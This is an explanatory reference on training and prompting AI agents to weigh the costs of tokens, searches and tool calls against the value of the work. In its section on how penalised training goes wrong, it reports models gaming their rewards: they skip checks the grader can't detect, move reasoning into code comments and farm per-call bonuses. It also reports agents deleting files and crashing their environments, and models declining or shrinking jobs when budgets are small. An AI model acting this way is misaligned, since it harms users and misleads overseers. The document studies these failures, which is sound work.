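The researchers had Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, hold many conversations with a simulated user. For each pair of prices, they found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward and trained the model on the best examples of it. They also tested two larger Google models, which they gave the prices in prompts but did not train this way.

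| Price of a question | Trained Gemma 2 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Asked 55% of the time | 24% | 34% |
| 2 | 43% | 34% | 30% |
| 20 | 18% | 50% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as questions became more expensive, while Gemini 3 Flash asked less often. Both are now old models, so the table is better evidence of what the training added to Gemma than of what current models can do without it. At prices it hadn't seen in training, the trained model asked at rates between those for the nearest prices it had seen.

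The model was less reliable on individual questions. When α rose from 0 to 20 and the best course of action changed, the model made the right change in 45% of cases on one set of questions and 62% on another. When β rose from 0.1 to 5, it correctly changed whether it covered several meanings in only 9% of cases on the first set and 14% on the second. Of the six tests, the model passed the test of direction for both α and β but often failed the test of amount.

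### What priced searches reveal about knowledge

To decide whether a search is worthwhile, a model also needs some idea of whether it already knows the answer. In *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) trained models with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for searching. On questions that required several steps, accuracy was 7.6% better than with earlier methods for efficient searching.

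The training also taught the models to request searches mostly on questions they couldn't answer alone, although the researchers hadn't rewarded this directly. If a developer treats each request as "I don't know", the model can abstain from those questions when no search is available. Gul and colleagues found that it did this about as well as models trained specifically to abstain. They didn't have to work out in advance which facts the model knew, because the penalty on searches had trained it to make that distinction.

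The search penalty still affects what "I don't know" means. Suppose a search reduces the reward by 0.1 and makes the model 90% likely to be right. The model should search whenever its chance of being right from memory is below 80%. If search were unavailable, it would then decline a question that it had a 75% chance of getting right. With a penalty of 0.5, it would abstain only when its chance was below 40%. A hospital and a quiz app would need different thresholds, but a model trained with a single penalty gives them the same one.

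### A preference or a habit of brevity

Thinking Machines noticed that Inkling's written reasoning became more concise during training and lost words that grammar normally requires. The company had rewarded only lower token use, not the style itself. A model can save tokens by leaving out small words without judging whether a step is worth taking.

A common argument in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend, is that training strengthens whatever produced the higher-scoring attempts but doesn't install the reward formula in the model as a goal. One model might write less because it compares the value of a step with the tokens it uses. Another might stop at the first plausible answer. If both use the same number of tokens and get the same results on the training tasks, they earn the same reward, so the scores don't favour either. Developers who see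 shorter outputs therefore know only that training changed the model's behaviour.

Distillation makes the connection between the reward and the model even less direct. In the last stage of training V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek had the final version imitate more than 40 teacher models. Some of its economy may therefore come from copying models whose attempts were subject to the penalty.

The argument shows that a penalty needn't produce a preference, but doesn't rule out that it could. A child may start switching off lights to win praise and grow into an adult who compares electricity tariffs before buying a heater. The adult cares about cost even though the habit began with praise. By the same reasoning, if a model remains sensitive to costs in settings unlike its training, its disposition should count as a preference. A mentalist would also want evidence from inside the model.

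How far the disposition extends is therefore an empirical question. A model trained with a fixed λ might at best weigh benefits against one built-in price, or it might simply give short answers. There is better evidence of cost-sensitivity in the model that Berant and colleagues trained, since it responded to new prices, but they tested it on the kinds of question and the two costs used in training. Wang and Xu's result is a reason not to expect broader transfer, because the habit they trained in a game didn't carry over to maths problems. For now, the evidence supports calling the result of price-conditioned training a narrow preference, which may not extend beyond the things that had a price during training.

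### How penalised training goes wrong

If the penalty is too high, a model may stop trying on the tasks that need the most effort. *HMPO* (2026) warns that a simple length penalty can lead a model to give very short, wrong answers. When Srinivasan raised the penalty for a tool call to 1.0, equal to the reward for a correct answer, the agent responded correctly to a badly set reward and stopped using tools altogether. It solved only 53.5% of tasks, compared with nearly all of them when tool calls carried no penalty.

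Even a small penalty can have this effect if it applies regardless of what a task needs. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) tested a reward that was reduced by 10% if the model used any tool. The resulting model searched too little on questions that required outside knowledge, a policy the researchers called "tool-shy".

Applying the penalty to every answer encourages a model to give up too soon on hard tasks, so several methods apply it only to correct answers. In *HMPO*, every wrong answer scores zero, however long it took. This gives the model no reason to stop working on a task it can't do. A coding agent trained this way could spend $40 on a bug it can't fix and score the same as one that stopped after $1 and told the user.

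*SAAS* (2026) goes further and sorts questions by whether the model needs to search. It penalises every search on questions the model can answer alone, but only the surplus searches on questions that need some. This should prevent excessive caution, but it puts no penalty on a necessary search, however much it costs. If a search costs $2 and the answer is worth $1, the model should skip the search even though it can't answer without it.

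A model may also learn to skip checks because the software that scores its work doesn't detect every fault. Suppose a test suite has a 3% chance of catching a fault, and running it and reading the output takes 2,000 tokens. At λ = 0.00001 per token, running the suite lowers the reward by 0.02. If the scoring software would detect every fault that the suite catches, running the suite also adds 0.03 on average, and the model should learn to run it. If the software would detect only half of them, running the suite adds only 0.015, and training would teach the model to skip it. Users would then be left with the faults that both the model and the software missed. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, but it applies whenever a check protects users from something that the reward leaves out.

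Rewarding useful steps instead can cause the opposite problem. Srinivasan gave one agent a small bonus for each call to a suitable tool. The agent made 8.1 calls per task, in episodes limited to ten steps, collecting the bonus repeatedly. In *ProMMSearchAgent*, a model rewarded for every tool call searched on nearly every question.

A length penalty can also lead a model to move its reasoning into text that is penalised less. During Composer 2's training, Cursor noticed that the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments. Cursor doesn't blame the length penalty, which covered several kinds of tokens, and it responded by adding other rewards for good behaviour. But a penalty that counts only some of the text, such as DeepSeek's, which counts only reasoning tokens, does create this incentive. If a model moved 1,000 tokens of reasoning into comments, it would reduce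 its penalty without reducing the bill, and the next programmer would have to read them.

The same pressure can have good results. Cognition, another developer of coding agents, added a length penalty when it trained SWE-1.6. The model looped less, and it more often called several tools at once instead of waiting for each result. Parallel calls reduce the number of times the model rereads its history, though they can waste money if the first result would have made the others unnecessary.

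DeepSeek limits the total token penalty for any one attempt, so once an attempt reaches that limit, further tokens reduce its reward no further. This stops the penalty from overwhelming the reward for a correct answer, but it also removes the incentive to stop in the runs that have already used the most tokens. Ending a loop like Albergotti's would still require a separate step limit.

### Telling concern for the payer from a dislike of length

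Most length penalties tie cost to output length throughout training, so researchers have to vary the two separately to find out which one a model responds to.

| Situation | If the model only dislikes long outputs | If it weighs the payer's cost |
|---|---|---|
| A one-line command starts a $30 cloud job, while 2,000 tokens of reasoning would give the same answer | Runs the command | Writes out the reasoning |
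| Credit that can't be used for anything else expires tonight, and another check might help | Skips the check | Runs the check |
| A brief answer would leave the user with an hour of extra work | Gives the brief answer | Writes more |
| The same bill falls on a student with $2 left instead of a large firm | Acts the same | Takes more care before spending |

The first situation gives the clearest result because the cheaper choice is the longer one. At $25 per million tokens, the reasoning costs five cents.

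A simple preference for brevity can't fully explain the results of the experiment by Berant and colleagues. Clarifying questions are short, yet their model asked fewer of them as the penalty for asking rose. It had evidently learned something about questions apart from how to respond to a penalty on length. But the user was simulated and lost nothing by replying, and α was only a number in the prompt. The model could have learned not to ask when α was large without connecting the number to anyone's time.

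During training, DeepSeek's agents sometimes deleted important files or crashed the computer environment they were working in. A penalty on reasoning tokens doesn't cover that damage, so DeepSeek counted each such crash as a failed attempt and reported it to the training system as a separate signal. An agent with a general concern for the people its work affects might need fewer such corrections, but a token penalty does little to train that concern.

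Training could connect costs to a person more directly. Berant and colleagues suggest that models could eventually infer prices from users' preferences or feedback. A developer could also describe the payer in each training prompt and choose λ to match. The model might be trained on prompts about a student with $2 left, a firm with spare credit and a doctor waiting for a result, then tested on new descriptions, such as a small charity spending the last of a grant. If it adjusted its spending sensibly, it would have learned to work out a cost from somebody's circumstances.

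The model might still have learned only to spend less whenever a prompt mentions somebody poor. To check, researchers could keep the student and the $2 but add that the university reimburses every charge immediately. A model that bases its spending on the harm to the student should be willing to spend more, while one that reacts to the word "student" would spend the same as before.

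## Cost-sensitivity as reasoning over stated prices

A model whose training never involved prices could still spend a student's last $2 carefully if the prompt stated what each step costs and asked the model to spend the money as the student would want. The model doesn't need its own concern about money, only a willingness to serve the person who set the task, which developers already train for. The stated prices can also change from one run to the next without retraining. But the model has to estimate several of the other inputs to its calculation, and bad estimates can lead it to spend the money badly.

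### What the calculation needs

Under the rule for taking one more step, an agent compares Δp × V with C. It needs the chance of success with and without the step (to find Δp), the value of success (V), and the cost of the step (C), which is a price multiplied by a quantity. A prompt can state the price and the value, but the quantity and the two chances depend on the task, and often nobody knows them beforehand.

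A web search costs more than its fee. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' economic decisions, lists fees of $5 to $14 per thousand searches, or at most 1.4 cents per search. But the agent also has to read the results, and at $8 per million tokens, reading 5,000 tokens costs another 4 cents. If the search raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 75%, it is worth the total of 5.4 cents only when a right answer is worth more than 36 cents. An agent that counted only the fee would put that threshold at about 9 cents and search too often.

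The value of success matters as much as the price and varies far more from job to job. Zellinger and Thomson compared models using prices per mistake that ranged from $0.0001 to $10,000.

### Boxes and the value of thinking

Economists worked out how to make a series of such decisions long before language models existed. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), Martin Weitzman imagined a row of closed boxes. The searcher knows the chances of finding each possible prize in a box and the cost of opening it, and can keep only the best prize found. Weitzman showed that the searcher needs just one number for each box, its reservation price z, which satisfies

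cost of opening = average amount by which the prize exceeds z

If a prize is below z, its excess over z counts as zero. The searcher opens the boxes from highest z to lowest and stops when the best prize so far is at least as large as every remaining z.

Suppose two boxes cost $1 each to open. One has a 50% chance of holding $10, the other has a 10% chance of holding $50, and otherwise they are empty. Both prizes average $5, but z is $8 for the safer box, since 0.5 × ($10 − $8) = $1, and $40 for the riskier one, since 0.1 × ($50 − $40) = $1. The searcher should open the riskier box first, because finding it empty costs only $1 and leaves the safer box available. Similarly, an agent trying to speed up a slow program might sensibly start with an idea that is quick to test and will probably fail, but would help enormously if it worked.

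In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same kind of analysis to thinking. The value of a computation is how much it improves the agent's choice, minus the cost of the time it takes. Thinking that couldn't change the choice is therefore worth nothing. For example, an agent that would submit its code even after a failed test wastes the $0.40 it spends running the test suite.

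An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too soon when several steps are useful only together. Suppose a job is worth 1 and needs two tools, which cost 0.1 each. The first tool adds nothing alone, so the one-step rule rejects it, although buying both would leave a gain of 0.8. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) avoids this mistake by comparing the value of stopping now with the value of the best later stopping point. An agent can't make that comparison exactly while it works, because it doesn't yet know which tools it will need. The paper makes the comparison on examples where the needed tools are known and uses the results to train a stopping rule.

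### Three experiments with stated costs

Ding and colleagues tested how well a small model, Qwen3-8B, makes these decisions when the prompt states the cost of each action. Their method, Calibrate-Then-Act, estimates the relevant probabilities and adds them to the prompt.

They began with a version of Weitzman's problem in which one of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The agent can guess at any time, but each box it opens before guessing multiplies its reward by γ. Suppose the boxes have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of holding the prize. An immediate guess is then worth 0.6 on average. Opening the most likely box first is worth 0.74 when γ is 0.8 but only 0.45 when γ is 0.5, so the agent should open it in the first case and guess immediately in the second.

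Ding and colleagues summarise the best policy as guessing when the most likely box has a chance above γ, and opening that box otherwise. This summary can be wrong when there are three boxes. If the chances are 45%, 27.5% and 27.5% and γ is 0.5, an agent following it would open the most likely box, even though opening it is worth 0.36 and guessing is worth 0.45.

In 100 games, Qwen3-8B matched the researchers' policy 23% of the time when the prompt left out the probabilities and 94% when it included them. Its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the policy's 0.649. No model could have found the best policy without the probabilities, so we can't infer much about its ability from the 23%. The 94% match rate shows that even a small model can do this arithmetic once it has the numbers.

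In the second task, the agent answered factual questions and could make a look-up first, which multiplied the reward by γ. Suppose its accuracy is 0.6 after a look-up and 0.3 from memory. At γ = 0.6, the expected reward with a look-up is 0.36, so the agent should make one. At γ = 0.4, it is only 0.24, so the agent should answer from memory. The agent should switch at γ = 0.5, where both options have an expected reward of 0.3.

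| Approach | Questions looked up | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always look up | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-8B without written reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-8B with written reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| The same, told its chance of being right from memory | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The most accurate approach got a lower reward than the two below it in the table because it used almost every look-up, and each one reduced its reward. Telling the model its chance of being right helped it choose when to look things up, but raised the average reward by only 0.01. The improvement was much smaller than in the box game, where the prompt gave the exact chances rather than estimates based on the model's stated confidence.

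The third task is the closest to ordinary coding. The agent had to load a data file without knowing which character separated the columns, which quotation mark the file used, or whether to skip a header line. It could test for these one at a time or guess and run its code. File names gave clues, and the most likely option for each feature was right about 67% of the time, so guessing all three this way would be right about 30% of the time.

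Whether to guess depends on the prices. Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.9, and a failed attempt reveals nothing.

| Cost of running the code | Test all three, then run | Run first, test only if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Low (multiplies the reward by 0.95) | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| High (multiplies the reward by 0.66) | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The agent trained with reinforcement learning still tested first at every price, although its training examples contained the link between file names and formats. When the prompt included a separate program's predictions about the format, the agent ran its code first more often when the price of running it was low, even without further training. Across the whole mix of prices, the trained agent that always tested first earned almost as much as one trained with the predictions, averaging 0.259 compared with 0.268.

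### Finding the cheapest route

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents find the cheapest of several routes to the same result. The agent plans part of a trip, such as where to eat, in a fixed series of steps. Each step has its own tool with a random price between 15 and 25, and the agent can see the price list. Combined tools carry out several consecutive steps. A combined tool costs the sum of the separate tools' prices plus or minus a random amount, so it may be cheaper or more expensive than using them individually. If every run of consecutive steps except the full sequence has a combined tool, the agent can complete a five-step task in 15 ways and an eight-step task in 127.

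GPT-5 found the cheapest route in 95.5% of the five-step jobs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 83.7%, while none of the other eight models reached 60%. On eight-step jobs, GPT-5 fell below 75%. Models that listed more of the possible routes while planning tended to do better, so the difficulty seems to come largely from searching for routes rather than from indifference to price.

An exact match is also a strict standard. GPT-4o found the cheapest route only 13.7% of the time, but in runs without repeated or unnecessary calls, its average overspending was 0.23. If that figure is in the same units as the prices, it is tiny compared with the 100 or so that a five-step job costs. Models found the cheapest route more often when prices differed more and a mistake would be more expensive.

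In a harder version, prices changed mid-task without notice. GPT-5's success rate fell by around 20 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. In the most difficult setting, GPT-5 found the cheapest route only 34.9% of the time. Both models lost only about 5 to 10 points when they were notified that a tool had become unavailable, although losing a tool changed the cheapest route more than new prices did. The agents evidently had trouble noticing the new prices. Coding agents face similar changes. If the cache expires while a user is on a break, rereading the history becomes much more expensive, and the model may have no way to tell.

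All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) ran a similar test on some newer models, which have also since been superseded. It took 106 planning tasks that all five of its models had already solved and added alternative tools at different prices. Gemini 3 Pro still produced correct plans for more than 91% of the tasks, at the lowest average cost. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made many more mistakes and its plans cost markedly more, so being able to do a task did not guarantee being able to do it cheaply.

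### Predicting how much a job will use

CostBench gives the agent the full price of each call. A token price list gives only the price per token, so the agent has to predict how many tokens the job will need. That number can vary widely even for the same problem. When Bai and colleagues had a model attempt the same coding problem four times, its most expensive run cost, on average, about twice as much as its cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited files they had already worked on.

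Human judgements of difficulty are a weak guide to how many tokens a model will use. On about 11% of the problems that experts expected to take more than an hour, models used fewer tokens than on the average problem that experts expected to take under 15 minutes.

The agents' own predictions were not much better, even though the agents could inspect the code before predicting. The best correlation between predicted and actual token use was 0.39, which means the predictions explained only about 15% of the variation. Most models were worse at predicting how many tokens they would read than how many they would write, although reading makes up most of the bill.

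These agents consistently underestimated what jobs would cost, so their errors add up over many jobs, whereas random errors would partly cancel out. An agent that expects to spend $2 on a job worth $3 will start it, and if the job costs $5, the user loses $2. A developer could partly correct this by comparing past predictions with past bills. If jobs usually cost 2.5 times the prediction, software could multiply each new prediction by 2.5 before the agent decides whether to start.

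That correction might no longer hold after a software update. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 tasks with two versions of Claude Code released a year apart. The model passed 34 tasks with the old version and 35 or 36 with the newer one. The version made little difference to success, but it did change the cost.

An agent can also revise its prediction as it works. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks were solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering questions that required searching, fixing real software problems and managing a simulated warehouse. The researchers first recorded each run without enforcing a budget. They then replayed it up to each step and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible within the budget.

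In all four settings, all five models underestimated what remained more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged the job possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, the warnings could save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that having software end each run at the model's first "impossible" would save 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

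Whether that is a good trade depends on the value of a success. Suppose a run costs $10, 40% of runs fail, and stopping the failing runs early halves their cost. The average saving is $2 per run. If stopping early also lowers the success rate by three percentage points, it is worthwhile only when a success is worth less than about $67. The actual threshold would be lower, because the researchers didn't count the tokens the model uses to make its predictions.

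Training can improve the warnings more easily than the ranges. Training on examples raised a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 25.5% to about 90% accuracy in judging whether it could still finish the puzzle within the budget. Even after further training, only 47% of its ranges contained the true figure. The skill also transferred poorly between tasks, and models kept only 17% to 36% of their score when they moved from the puzzle to the searches or the other way round. Projecting the warehouse's spending from its average so far was often about as accurate as asking the model.

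### Why cheaper tokens can produce a bigger bill

An agent that delegates part of a job to another model may not save money by picking the one with the cheapest tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the bills of eight models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its total bill was 38% higher.

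A model with a lower price per token can cost more to use, mainly because some models reason at much greater length than others. The first version of the study by Chen and colleagues includes a maths problem that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved. GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023 tokens, 461 of them reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 12,335, 11,749 of them reasoning. At $14 and $3 per million tokens respectively, GPT-5.2's answer cost 1.4 cents and Gemini's 3.7 cents. When the researchers left the cost of reasoning out of the bills, 70% of these price reversals disappeared.

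In the most extreme reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of questions despite its lower list price, partly because Haiku ran without extended reasoning. Comparing costs also means little without comparing the quality of the work. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $966 and GPT-5.6 Luna $381, although Haiku's list price was lower. But Haiku also scored about twice as high. In a clearer example from the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra had the same list price, yet Terra cost $1,109 to Sonnet's $2,011 and scored slightly higher.

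Caching can also cancel a price advantage. *Relay-Bench* (2026) tested three models on long chains of reasoning problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rates, but only 0.6% of its input came from the cache, compared with 95% for Claude Opus 4.7. The two cost almost the same to run, at $32.99 and $33.76, while GPT-5.5 cost $22.44.

An agent choosing a model therefore needs to know what similar jobs have cost and how often they succeeded. A model that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $1.00 per success on average, while one that costs $0.80 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs about $0.89. Such averages still can't predict a single bill precisely. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same maths questions six times, the longest reasoning was on average 2.6 times as long as the shortest, and in one case 9.7 times.

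### Arithmetic or concern?

Someone could object that a model that handles all these figures perfectly is only doing arithmetic and shows no concern for the payer. It would do the same sums if the dollars were points in a game, as they were in Ding and colleagues' tasks, where no user lost anything.

One reply is that a good adviser also reasons about costs without bearing them. An accountant who compares two leases for a client needn't feel anything about the client's rent. The client wants the accountant to use the right figures, calculate correctly and recommend the better lease, even if the other would earn the accountant a commission. Most people would be happy for an agent to handle their money this way, and would say that the accountant had weighed the cost to the client.

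But a good accountant would also ask about anything the client forgot to mention, such as a year's notice required by one lease, and would question a rent that seemed ten times too low before doing any sums. They would be wary of a figure supplied by the landlord, just as an agent should be wary of a price that a vendor has written into its tool's description.

A test for concern in a model could leave a cost out of the stated prices. Suppose the prompt gives $0.40 as the price of running a test suite with an expected gain of $1.50. According to its instructions, the suite also locks a shared database for 20 minutes, and six colleagues are using that database. At $30 an hour, their lost time is worth $60. A model that only calculates with the stated prices will run the suite. A model with some concern for the people its work affects, even if it is no better at arithmetic, would add the missing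 cost or ask whether the suite can wait until evening.

### When nobody states a price

The prompt may contain no prices, as with the opening prompt that Bolin described for Codex. A model might remember some prices from its training text, but that text can't include the model's own price if the developer set it after training. Remembered prices can also be badly out of date. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens when it was released in 2023, while GPT-5.2 cost $1.75. An agent running on GPT-5.2 that assumed GPT-4's price would overestimate the cost of reading by a factor of about 17 and might leave useful files unopened.

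Often, though, the agent doesn't need an exact price. The test suite with an expected gain of $1.50 is worth running whether it costs $0.10, $0.40 or $1.20. An agent that has never seen the price can estimate whether it could plausibly exceed $1.50, and needs to look up or request the price only if that is unclear.

The value of success is harder to work out, and a model's judgement of it can depend on how the question is asked. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models. The models compared pairs of gambles, some presented as sales leads, and often chose the safer gamble but put a higher selling price on the riskier one. These separate judgements often disagreed even at the highest reasoning settings. People showed the same inconsistency in psychology experiments in the 1970s.

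An agent that acted on both kinds of judgement could lose its user money. Suppose it values the riskier lead at $12 and the safer one at $10, but picks the safer one when offered a choice. It might buy the riskier lead for $12, swap it for the safer one, and sell that for $10.

Stating only some of the prices can be worse than stating none. Suppose the prompt gives the full cost of a web search as 5.4 cents but no price for asking the user a question. An agent that minimised the stated cost might ask ten questions to avoid ten searches, saving 54 cents. If each question took 30 seconds to answer and the user's time was worth $30 an hour, the answers would take $2.50 of that time. *Paying to Know* (2026), which discusses shopping agents that buy facts about products, recommends treating a person's time as one more tool with a price. The agent would stop buying facts when the next one was worth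 less than its price or less than the cost of bothering someone.

### The cost of calculating

Deciding whether a step is worthwhile also uses tokens. At $40 per million tokens, 1,000 tokens of reasoning cost 4 cents. That is reasonable before running a $0.40 test suite, but wasteful before opening a 500-token file, which costs 0.4 cents to read at the normal price. An agent that reasoned this long before every step of a hundred-step run would add $4 to a bill that would otherwise be $6.

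Bai and colleagues found that having GPT-5.2 predict a job's token use cost less than 6% of what the job itself cost. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was about 32%. For two older Claude models, the prediction cost more than twice as much as the job.

A prediction is worth its cost only if it changes enough decisions. Suppose each job is worth $10, and four out of five cost $5 while the fifth costs $20. An agent that accepts every job gains $2 on average. With a perfect prediction, it could decline the expensive jobs and raise its average gain to $4, so the prediction is worth $2 per job. The average job costs $8, so a perfect prediction is worth buying at 6% of that, or $0.48, but loses money at 32%, or $2.56. Real predictions are far from perfect, so they are worth less.

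An agent could keep calculating whether each calculation is worthwhile, and then whether that calculation is, without ever starting the job. Russell and Wefald recognised that working out the exact value of every possible computation would take too long, so they proposed rough estimates that look only one step ahead. A coding agent could avoid more of this calculation by working out a rule once and reusing it. For instance, it might decide at the start to run any check costing less than $1 on code that handles payments. It would then have to notice if the price of those checks changed during the run, which even the best models in CostBench had trouble doing.

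## Cost-sensitivity imposed by limits and settings

An agent can follow a rule about resource use without working it out itself, if someone else sets the rule and has software apply it. Developers can cut a model off at a fixed point, tell it how much it may use, or reduce the effort it puts into everything. Anthropic offers all three controls, which differ greatly in how much of the decision they leave to the model.

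| Control | What it limits | Does the model know? | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| max_tokens | Tokens written in one response | No | The response stops, even in mid-sentence |
| Task budget | New tokens read or written during a run | Yes, from a running countdown | The model should wrap up, but can go over |
| Effort setting | No fixed amount | It gets a level, such as low or high | There is no limit to reach |

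### Caps that the model can't see

When a response reaches max_tokens, Anthropic's software cuts it off and gives the cap as the reason. According to the how-to site All Things How, the model can't see the cap, so it can't put the important part first or finish early. It writes the same way with 500 tokens left as with 50,000, and the response may end in the middle of a command.

This cap also limits the cost of an agent's run only loosely, because it applies to each response separately. At $40 per million tokens written, a cap of 128,000 tokens allows up to $5.12 per response, and a run can include any number of responses. The cap doesn't limit what the model reads, which makes up most of the bill when a run is long. An agent stuck in a loop like Albergotti's, writing a little each time, might never reach the cap.

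A cap on the whole run has to come from the harness. Docker's *Budget* describes such a cap in the company's tool for running agents. Users can limit the money, tokens or working time a run uses, and the run stops with a message naming the limit it crossed. None of these limits is set by default.

### A countdown that the model can see

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* announced the launch of task budgets alongside a new model. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that a developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens for everything the model does in response to one user message. Anthropic's servers then insert a running countdown, which the model uses to prioritise its work and finish properly. At the end of November 2026, task budgets were still in beta and worked with Fable 5.2 and most other recent Claude models, but not inside Claude Code.

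Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The model may exceed it if stopping partway through an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. Developers who also want a hard cap have to set max_tokens.

The countdown is a poor measure of what a run costs. It counts each tool result once, when the model first receives it, and leaves out the history that the harness resends at every step. The hundred-step run priced at the start of this reference would use about 200,000 tokens of its budget and cost about $6. Another hundred steps would use another 200,000 tokens but cost about $10. A model that paced itself by the countdown would treat both sets of steps as equally expensive.

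Developers can keep the remaining budget precise by sending their own figure with each request, but this can be expensive. Changing the number changes the prompt, so the model can no longer reuse cached text that includes it. If this invalidated the whole cache at every step, the first hundred steps would cost $97.

A budget can also be too small to be useful. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warns of "refusal-like behavior" when the budget is clearly insufficient, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding. The model may decline the job, do a much smaller version of it, or stop early with a partial result. If the developer can't afford more, declining at once costs the least. If the developer only guessed at a number, they lose work that was worth paying for. Anthropic advises measuring the token use of ordinary runs first and starting with a budget that 99% of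 them would stay within.

According to the same June version, only the model receives the countdown, and Anthropic's replies to the developer don't include it. In Claude Code, by contrast, only the user can look up the cost.

### Effort settings

An effort setting adjusts how much work a model does without specifying an amount. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max, and describes them as a "behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, a model makes fewer tool calls, combines several operations into one, and starts work without explaining its plan. It still thinks about hard problems, but for less time. At high effort, it may check more and write longer summaries.

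Saving tokens this way can reduce the quality of the work. Anthropic warns that on long agent jobs at low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop too soon. When a customer chooses max effort, Fable 5.2 works "without regard to token cost", often for only a small gain over the next level down.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) connected the model's effort control to business customers' worries about their bills. But many people never change the effort setting, so they get the provider's default. In February 2026, Anthropic set Claude Code to high effort for Opus 4.6, and users soon complained that the model sometimes thought for too long. On the developer platform, the default was also high for Opus 5 but is medium for Opus 5.5, so a developer who changed only the model's name would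 have got lower effort without asking for it. Anthropic explains in its training material that the effort level also affects how fast subscribers use up their allowance.

### How a limit implies a price

None of these controls includes a price, but a limit can lead to the same choices as one. For example, an agent might have two tasks that it works on in blocks of equal cost, with each further block on a task worth less than the one before.

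| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| First block | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| Second block | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Third block | $0.50 | $0.20 |

If a block costs $0.75, the agent should do every block worth more than that, which means two on each task. These four blocks cost $3 and are worth $11. An agent that doesn't know the price but has a budget of four blocks will make the same choice, as long as it uses them where they are worth most. The fourth-best block is worth $1 and the fifth-best $0.50, so the budget has the same effect as any price between those two, which is called its shadow price.

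A budget of six would also cover the third block on each task, so the user would pay $1.50 for work worth $0.70. With a budget of two, the user would save $1.50 compared with a budget of four, but lose work worth $3.

Even a well-chosen limit becomes wrong when the price changes, because a budget set in blocks still allows the same number of blocks and a budget set in dollars changes that number too much.

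| Price of a block | Blocks worth doing | With a four-block budget | With a $3 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.375 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| $0.75 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $1.50 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The four-block budget fails the movement test. The $3 budget passes the movement and direction tests but fails the amount test.

The order of the work matters too. An agent that finished task A before starting task B would get $10.50 of value from its four blocks, and one that finished B first would get $9.20. A visible budget at least gives the agent a reason to start with the best blocks. An agent that can't see its cap has no reason to think that anything will be left undone.

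A limit can therefore replace weighing cost against value when the jobs are similar, the price is steady, somebody has measured what the work is worth, and unfinished work keeps its value. A company that has an agent check the same code every night can set a sensible limit and leave it alone. A limit works badly for an agent that fixes a typo in one run and a payment fault in the next, because any single limit will be too high for the typo or too low for the fault. It also works badly for a database migration, where stopping halfway may be worse than not starting.

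Martin Weitzman argued in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a regulator who is unsure how people will respond should prefer a limit to a price if each extra unit does much more harm than the last. A hard cap of $2 is therefore the safer choice for a student with $2 left, because spending a third dollar would hurt far more than spending the second. A price is enough for a large firm, since the thousandth dollar hurts it about as much as the first.

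### What changes when an agent knows its budget

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested how agents behave when they can't see their tool-use limits. Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, answered questions from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web searching. It could search and open pages, with a separate limit on each, and the harness ended the run when the model reached either limit.

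| Agent | Allowance for each tool | Average searches | Right answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a budget display | 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ |
| Without a budget display | 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ |
| Without a budget display | 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ |
| With a budget display | 10 | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ |

The agent made about 14 searches whether it was allowed 30 or 100. It usually stopped because it believed it had an answer or was stuck. An agent with good judgement wouldn't keep searching just because it could, but this one got nearly nine questions in ten wrong and left most of its larger allowance unused.

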